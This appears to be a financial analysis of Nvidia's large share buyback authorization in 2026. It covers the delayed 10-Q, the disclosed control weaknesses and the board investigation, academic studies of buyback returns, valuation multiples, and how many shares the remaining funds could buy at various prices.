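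Both reports mentioned that Nvidia now divides its revenue by the country where the customer has its headquarters, rather than the country of the customer's billing address. As a result, Singapore no longer appears in the list. The New York Times reported that Nvidia made the change after the paper's October 2025 article about Megaspeed.

An innocent explanation for the change is that billing addresses were a poor guide to where the chips went. Many customers used Singapore for invoices but received their chips elsewhere, and shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, according to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025. Nvidia acknowledges in the 10-Q that headquarters aren't a good guide either. The change could have made it harder for investors to notice sales that might end up in China, but it could not have increased total revenue.

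### The late 10-Q and the control weaknesses

Nvidia usually files its 10-Q on the day it reports results. This time the deadline was 4 December, 40 days after the quarter ended. On 1 December, Kress told a UBS conference that Nvidia was "well into completing our 10-Q," according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). On the day of the deadline, Nvidia notified the SEC that it would file late. Combs reported in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (2026) that Huang's testimony to Congress contributed to the delay.

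In the notice, Nvidia disclosed material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting. These controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as approvals, reconciliations and rules on conflicts of interest. Under SEC rules, a material weakness is a deficiency that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time, even if none has occurred.

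Nvidia's weaknesses concern its top managers. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that senior management did not disclose relationships as the conflict-of-interest policy required, and that employees did not pass some hotline complaints to the right people. Nvidia also said that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top."

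Private relationships are relevant to a notice about accounting. Companies have to disclose significant transactions with related parties, such as a business that an executive or a close family member controls, because the terms may be unusually generous. Accountants often learn of these connections only from executives' declarations. If executives leave something out, the accountants may not know which sales to examine. An unreported relationship doesn't by itself make a customer a related party legally, but someone has to check whether the customer is one.

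On 3 December, Nvidia decided that investors should no longer rely on the conclusions about its controls in its annual report for fiscal 2026 and the two quarterly reports since, or on the opinion on those controls by its auditor, PwC. Management had declared the company's disclosure controls effective as recently as August. Auditors give separate opinions on a large company's controls and on its financial statements, and Nvidia withdrew the assurance about its controls but not its reported revenue, profit or cash.

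Past filing delays have ended in different ways. Nvidia last missed a quarterly deadline in September 2006, while it was reviewing how it had dated employees' stock options. The review led it to restate several years of accounts, adding about $127 million of non-cash stock expense after tax. Super Micro filed its annual report for fiscal 2024 about six months late, after its auditor resigned. It reported material weaknesses but did not have to restate earlier results. MarketWatch quoted Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, as saying that Nvidia's material weakness "was expected."

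Nvidia's biggest numbers can also be checked against evidence from outside the company. Its hyperscale customers report their own spending in audited accounts, and Nvidia could not have paid for tens of billions of dollars of buybacks with cash it did not have. By The New York Times's count in October 2025, Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026 was $215.9 billion, so even if all those sales were improper, removing them would hardly change the comparison with Apple.

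Doubts about sales through Taiwan are harder to dismiss. Nvidia is re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products there complied with US export rules, and any effect on its accounts. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of which build servers for other companies, provided $27.0 billion of revenue in the July quarter, triple the amount a year earlier and 28% of the total. Only some shipments are under review. A breach wouldn't by itself mean that Nvidia invented the revenue, but it could lead to fines and tighter limits on future sales.

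Nvidia said it would file its 10-Q within the five-day extension, which runs to 9 December. As of 7 December, it had not done so. Filing would make the October figures more reliable, because SEC rules require an outside accountant to review quarterly statements before a company files them, and the chief executive and finance chief must each certify the report. If Huang is still chief executive, he will have to sign a certification about the controls that his own conduct has raised doubts about.

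### What this means for the buyback

A late 10-Q does not by itself stop a company from buying its own shares. If Nvidia files by 9 December, SEC rules treat the report as on time. If it misses that date, for about a year it cannot use the short registration form that lets large companies sell bonds to the public almost immediately. It could still borrow privately or use a slower form, but raising another $25 billion, the amount it raised in June, would take more work. Nasdaq would also send it a notice and normally give it 60 days to submit a plan for catching up.

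Undisclosed information is a more immediate obstacle, because a company that trades on it can be liable for insider trading even if it meets the conditions of Rule 10b-18. Since 8 November, Nvidia's directors have been receiving information from an investigation whose results could move the share price.

SEC Rule 10b5-1 gives companies a defense against insider trading claims when they buy shares under instructions given to a broker in advance. Nvidia has used such plans, so its buybacks may have continued in November and December. But it can't use the rule to speed them up. Changing the amount, price or timing of the purchases counts as adopting a new plan, and Nvidia can't adopt one under the rule while it holds important undisclosed information. An accelerated repurchase would also be difficult, because the bank would normally want written assurance that Nvidia has no such information.

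If Nvidia bought back shares while holding undisclosed bad news, the sellers would be less likely to bring a claim, because they would have received more than the shares were worth. Nvidia's remaining shareholders would bear the loss. The company would face a greater risk of such a claim if it learned privately that the investigation had cleared everyone, bought shares at a depressed price, and then announced the result.

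For now, the investigation makes it hard for Nvidia to speed up its buybacks as its schedule requires. If Nvidia bought nothing from 8 November until fiscal 2027 ends on 31 January, it would have to spend about $4.3 billion a week throughout fiscal 2028, up from the $3.4 billion a week it needed in October. Nvidia's 10-Qs usually list purchases made between the quarter's end and the filing date, so the late 10-Q should show whether it kept buying.

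## Academic studies and share prices: what a large authorization signals

A board can easily approve a buyback, so investors have to infer the directors' reasons. Huang and the Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne described the $150 billion increase as a sign of confidence in Nvidia's future business.

A less flattering explanation is that Nvidia has more cash than good uses for it. When the board approved $80 billion in buybacks in May 2026, Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* reported that Wall Street treats a big increase in payouts as a tacit admission that a company is running out of profitable places to invest. At a fast-growing company, such an increase may also mean that managers are preparing for slower growth.

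The directors may also think the shares are cheap. Huang's statement didn't mention this, but it is the reason executives give most often. In *Payout policy in the 21st century*, Brav, Graham, Harvey and colleagues (2005) surveyed 384 financial executives, and 86% agreed that companies buy back stock when it is good value. Executives would probably say this whether or not it were true, since few want to admit to overpaying.

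These explanations could all be true of Nvidia at once, but they predict different things. If directors know that business will be better than investors think, profits should improve after buyback announcements. If the company lacks good projects, investment should fall. If the shares are cheap, they should later beat those of similar companies.

### Share prices after an announcement

The best-known study of returns is *Market underreaction to open market share repurchases*, by Ikenberry, Lakonishok and Vermaelen (1995). They took 1,239 buybacks announced between 1980 and 1990 and compared each company's shares with those of companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio (net assets in the accounts divided by market capitalization). The shares gained about 3.5% around the announcement. An investor who bought them afterwards and held for four years earned 12.1% more in total than on the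 comparison companies.

The cheapest stocks produced most of that gain. Companies with the highest book-to-market ratios beat their comparison group by 45.3% over the four years, while those with the lowest ratios did not beat theirs. This fits the idea that some boards buy back stock because their shares are cheap, and that investors are slow to believe them.

Fama (1998), in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, argued that many long-run results of this kind shrink or disappear under reasonable changes of method. One difficulty is that the 1,239 cases are not fully independent, because buybacks cluster in time. Many companies announced them just after the stock market crash of October 1987, so a few good years for one type of stock could raise hundreds of the results together.

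Results from later samples differ. *The nature and persistence of buyback anomalies* (Peyer and Vermaelen, 2009) still found extra returns after buybacks announced between 1991 and 2001, mainly where the price had dropped sharply beforehand. But *The persistence of long-run abnormal returns following stock repurchases and offerings* (Fu and Huang, 2016) found none for 2003 to 2012, and linked the change to cheaper trading, more professional investors and better disclosure. All three apply to Nvidia, so the older results are a poor reason to expect its shares to do well.

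### How much companies end up buying

*Actual share reacquisitions in open-market repurchase programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) covers 450 programs announced between 1981 and 1990. Companies didn't yet have to publish their monthly purchases, so Stephens and Weisbach estimated them from changes in share counts and from cash flow statements. On average, companies bought 74% to 82% of the announced number of shares within three years. More than half bought the full amount, and about one in ten bought less than 5% of it.

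An average company with Nvidia's $235 billion to spend on buybacks would therefore spend between $174 billion and $193 billion by September 2029. Nvidia expects to spend all of it by January 2028. Companies may be more likely to complete buybacks now than in the 1980s. Bonaimé (2015) found in *Mandatory disclosure and firm behavior* that completion rates rose after the SEC began requiring the table of monthly purchases in 2004, presumably because outsiders could see which companies were not buying.

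Stephens and Weisbach also found that companies bought back more stock when their cash flow was high, including when it was higher than expected, and after their share price had fallen. The link with cash flow partly supports Huang's account. A company that expects a lot of cash can plan a large buyback, but it will probably buy less if the cash doesn't arrive.

### Profit and investment afterwards

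In *The information content of share repurchase programs*, Grullon and Michaely (2004) tested whether profits improve after buyback announcements, as they should if boards announce buybacks because they foresee better business. They studied thousands of programs announced between 1980 and 1997. The companies' operating profit relative to assets did not improve compared with that of similar companies that had not announced a buyback. Capital expenditure and research spending tended to decline, and the shares became less sensitive to swings in the wider market.

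They attribute this to the companies maturing. As a business runs out of new projects, it grows more slowly, becomes less risky and has cash left over. Share prices also rose more on the announcement at companies that seemed likely to waste money, which suggests shareholders were relieved to get the cash.

Lie (2005) reached a different result in *Operating performance following open market share repurchase announcements*. He matched companies more closely on their earlier performance, because performance tends to fall after an unusually good year whether or not a company buys back shares. With that correction, operating performance improved, but only at companies that bought back shares in the same quarter as the announcement.

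Lie's result makes sense because any board can approve a large buyback, but buying the shares uses cash that a struggling company would need. Nvidia spent about $7.7 billion in the four weeks between its announcement and the end of that quarter. By Lie's test, that puts Nvidia with the companies that improved, but $7.7 billion is only 3% of the $235 billion.

The idea that investors are relieved when a buyback leaves managers less cash to waste goes back to Jensen (1986). His *Agency costs of free cash flow, corporate finance, and takeovers* is a theoretical argument with examples but no sample. Jensen used "free cash flow" for the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital, a narrower meaning than the one in cash flow statements. He argued that managers like to run larger companies, so they are tempted to spend this surplus on bad projects.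 His main example was the oil industry. After prices soared in the 1970s, oil companies kept exploring when it was no longer profitable, and some bought retailers and makers of office equipment.

Jensen's theory gives Nvidia's shareholders a reason to welcome the buyback even if the business has peaked. But he considered promises of future payouts weak because managers can break them, and he preferred debt because a company that stops paying interest can be forced into bankruptcy. An authorization is weaker than any commitment he discussed. Nvidia also spent more on stakes in other companies than on its own shares in the first half of fiscal 2027. Under Jensen's theory, the size of the September authorization matters less than whether those stakes are good investments or wasteful ones like the oil companies' purchases of retailers.

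### Whether buybacks take money from investment

Critics such as Lazonick reverse the argument and blame buybacks for low investment. In *Profits without prosperity* (2014), he calculated that 449 companies in the S&P 500 spent 54% of their earnings, or $2.4 trillion, on buybacks from 2003 to 2012, and another 37% on dividends.

These figures don't show what would have happened without the buybacks. Companies can also raise money while they pay it out. Fried and Wang (2018), in *Are buybacks really shortchanging investment?*, found that S&P 500 companies paid out 96% of their net income from 2007 to 2016. But for all listed US companies, the figure was 41% after subtracting the money raised by issuing shares. Some of the cash from large, mature companies goes to younger ones that need it.

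*The real effects of share repurchases*, by Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), provides better evidence for the critics. Managers dislike reporting earnings per share even a cent below analysts' forecasts, and a buyback can raise the figure enough to avoid this. The study compared companies that would have just missed the forecast without a buyback with companies that would have just met it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, but those about to miss bought back many more shares, and they cut jobs and investment over the following year. In these cases, the buybacks probably caused the cuts.

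The finding applies to companies that would otherwise miss an earnings-per-share target and have to find money for buybacks. Nvidia is far from that position, since its earnings per share have hardly depended on buybacks and its research spending is growing quickly. If buybacks displaced another use of Nvidia's money, it was more likely buying other companies' shares or keeping cash for a downturn.

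### How far the averages apply to Nvidia

Most of these studies count every company equally, so small companies dominate the averages. Few analysts follow small companies, and their managers often know far more than investors do, whereas Nvidia is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. In the 1995 study, the smallest companies gained about 8% around the announcement and the largest about 2%. Nvidia's shares rose nearly 2% on 28 September, in line with the largest companies in that study.

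Nvidia's growth is much less ordinary. The companies that Grullon and Michaely describe had reached maturity, while Nvidia's revenue was doubling. Nvidia also appears to have some profitable places to invest, since its supply commitments have grown even faster than its sales. It seems to lack ways to spend $100 billion a year inside its own business, but a company that outsources its manufacturing can have a large surplus while demand is still rising.

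Share price performance varied widely after the earlier record authorizations. Apple's share price rose about 150% in the four years after its April 2013 record and about 270% in the four years after May 2018, while the S&P 500 rose 50% to 60% each time. Microsoft's fell about 9% in the four years after July 2004, while the index rose 14%, though Microsoft shareholders also received the $3 special dividend. Apple traded at about 10 times expected earnings in 2013 and about 15 times in 2018, and Microsoft at more than 20 times in 2004. This pattern fits the 1995 finding about cheap stocks, but three cases from two companies prove very little, and the iPhone contributed more to Apple's result than buybacks did.

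Nvidia is also hard to classify as cheap or expensive. In September it looked cheap at only 16.5 times forward earnings, but its market capitalization was, by a rough calculation, more than twenty times the net assets in its accounts. Ikenberry and his coauthors would therefore have put it among the expensive stocks, for which their 1995 study found no extra returns.

### The rise in September and the low multiple

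Nvidia's shares rose nearly 2%, adding about $100 billion to its market capitalization. The announcement came a month after its quarterly results, so the gain is easier to separate from earnings news than most reactions to buybacks. Apple's shares rose about 6% the day after it announced its record 2024 authorization, but it had reported quarterly results at the same time. Still, Nvidia's shares often move 2% on days without news, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the buyback.

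The shares kept rising for another week. On 6 October they reached a record $243.37 in early trading, which valued the company at $5.86 trillion, according to 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026). The Chinese financial site attributed the rise directly to the buyback and to Nvidia's six-week-old forecast of 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, compared with the 45% investors had expected. Investors were also moving money back into large technology companies.

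Even at the record price, the forward earnings multiple was only about 17, against a 15-year average of 30. A simple formula shows why that could mean either that the shares were cheap or that investors expected trouble. If a company pays out all its profit and the profit grows at a steady rate forever, then:

multiple = 1 ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the return investors want for holding the stock. If it is 10%, a company whose profit never grows is worth 10 times next year's earnings. The multiple rises to 16.7 if profit grows by 4% a year and falls to 6.7 if profit shrinks by 5% a year. Nvidia's multiple of 16.5 implies growth of 3.9% a year, while the old average of 30 implies 6.7%. The shares were therefore cheap in September if Nvidia's profit grows faster than 3.9% a year in the long run, and expensive if it grows more slowly, even though their multiple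 was the lowest since January 2015.

Interest rates also affect the multiple. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) put the yield on ten-year US government bonds at about 5% in early December, and it was below 3% for most of the 2010s. When safe bonds pay more, investors require a higher return from stocks. Raising the required return from 10% to 11% lowers the multiple for 4% growth from 16.7 to 14.3, even if the company's prospects don't change. Higher interest rates therefore explain part of the gap between 16.5 and 30.

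Chip companies' profits tend to surge and then collapse rather than grow steadily. Investors who expect a collapse pay a low multiple of earnings at the peak. In mid-2018, the memory maker Micron traded at about five times forward earnings, and its net income then fell from $14.1 billion to $6.3 billion in a year. Apple also traded at a low multiple, about 10 or 11 times forward earnings, in May 2016, when iPhone sales were falling. But by the end of 2025 its shares were worth more than ten times as much.

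Some analysts hoped that larger payouts would themselves raise Nvidia's multiple. In the note that Axios quoted in May, Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI cited Apple's increased payouts of 2016 and 2017 as a precedent. This is a weak precedent for buybacks, because Apple's buyback increases in those years were smaller than the one in 2015, and the big jump came only in 2018. Growing sales of services and Warren Buffett's purchases of Apple stock are at least as likely to have raised Apple's multiple.

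### From $243 to $125.53

Nvidia's multiple rose only slightly after the September announcement, then fell sharply. By 20 November the shares had dropped for seven weeks in a row and closed at $125.53, 48% below the October record. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, put the loss of market value at about $2.7 trillion, which left Nvidia fourth behind Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet.

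The authorization could hardly have prevented this. Nvidia was spending about $1.9 billion a week on its shares in October, less than 0.1% of its market value. A buyback of that size can support the price only if it changes what investors believe about the business.

Five of the seven falling weeks ended before 8 November, when the directors opened their investigation of Huang, so doubts about Nvidia's management can't explain the whole decline, though they clearly explain part of it. The shares fell 22.9% in the week that brought news of the SEC inquiry, then rose 31.5% on 23 November, the day the board reinstated Huang, according to *Nvidia feiert Huangs Rückkehr, der S&P 500 holt nur die Hälfte auf* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, credited his return with adding almost $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. That is probably too high, because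 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, also rose 6.8% that day. Even so, the shares moved many times as far on the news about Huang as they had on the news of the record buyback.

Nvidia's shares soon fell again. On 4 December, the day the company missed its filing deadline, the price was $139.58 around noon, down 7.3%, according to *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026). MarketWatch reported a final loss of 7.8%, which implies a close of about $139. The late filing was only part of the reason. AMD and Broadcom, chip companies without Nvidia's accounting problems, fell 7.8% and 8.1%, according to Associated Press, after a report that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets.

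Hanson (2026), in *Nvidia Sinks 7% on Delayed 10-Q*, reported that the shares fell a further 7% on Monday 7 December, which would put the price near $129, and that they traded at less than 10 times forward earnings. In September, the price was about $226, or 16.5 times forward earnings, which implies that analysts expected earnings of about $13.70 per share. A multiple below 10 at $129 implies that they still expected more than $12.90. The price had therefore fallen by over 40% since September, while the forecasts had fallen by 6% at most.

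Investors are therefore now willing to pay much less for the same expected profit. Analysts are often slow to cut their forecasts, so the forecasts may still fall. If they hold, the formula implies that the company's profit will either never grow again after next year or rise and then drop steeply. With a required return of 10%, for example, a multiple of 9.4 is about right for profit that rises by 50% in the second year, stays there for another year and then falls permanently by nearly half.

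The late filing may hold down Nvidia's share price for some time. MarketWatch's *Nvidia is scrambling to beat an SEC filing deadline* (2026) cited research by the firm Citrini on betting against companies that file late. Doing so while buying the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, typically returned 7% over nine months. Citrini called the results "lumpy," and they exclude financing costs. Late filers are also usually much smaller than Nvidia and often in worse financial health.

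### How many shares $227.3 billion buys

On 25 October, Nvidia had $227.3 billion left to spend on buybacks, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The table shows how many of Nvidia's about 24.1 billion outstanding shares that sum would buy at different prices, if the buying did not move the price.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Shares bought with $227.3 billion | As a share of the total |
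|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September, before the announcement | about $226 | 1.01 billion | 4.2% |
| 6 October, record | $243.37 | 0.93 billion | 3.9% |
| 20 November | $125.53 | 1.81 billion | 7.5% |
| 23 November | about $165 | 1.38 billion | 5.7% |
| 4 December | about $139 | 1.64 billion | 6.8% |
| 7 December | about $129 | 1.76 billion | 7.3% |

The same money would buy almost twice as much of Nvidia at the November low as at the October record. The $150 billion increase alone equals 4.8% of the company's market value at $129 a share, up from 2.8% when the board approved it. That is now a higher percentage than Apple's $110 billion authorization, which was 4.1% of Apple's value in 2024, but only because Nvidia's share price has fallen so much.

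Nvidia paid more for the shares it has already bought than they would cost now. The shares it bought for $39.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 would cost $26.2 billion at $129 each. It spent about $22 billion more in the October quarter. If it paid an average of $225 per share, which is a guess until the 10-Q appears, it got about 98 million shares that would now cost $12.6 billion. In total, Nvidia spent about $62 billion on shares it could have bought in December for about $39 billion.

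The $23 billion difference went to the shareholders who sold. It comes to about 95 cents per remaining share, which is small compared with the $114 that each share has lost since the record. It is a loss only if the December price reflects what the shares are worth. If they are worth $250, Nvidia paid less than their value at $196, though it would have paid even less at the December price.

Dittmar and Field (2015), in *Can managers time the market?*, found that companies that rarely buy back shares tend to pay less than the average market price, while those that buy often do less well. Nvidia buys almost every quarter, usually more when it has more cash, and it has had the most cash when its shares were expensive.

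Nvidia can now buy its shares at a much lower price, but it has less freedom to do so. S&P Global Ratings put its credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade in late November, according to Inquisitr, so borrowing for extra purchases could become more expensive. The investigation limits new instructions to the broker, but companies often write their original instructions so that purchases increase as the price drops. If Nvidia did so before November, its buying may have sped up without any new decision.
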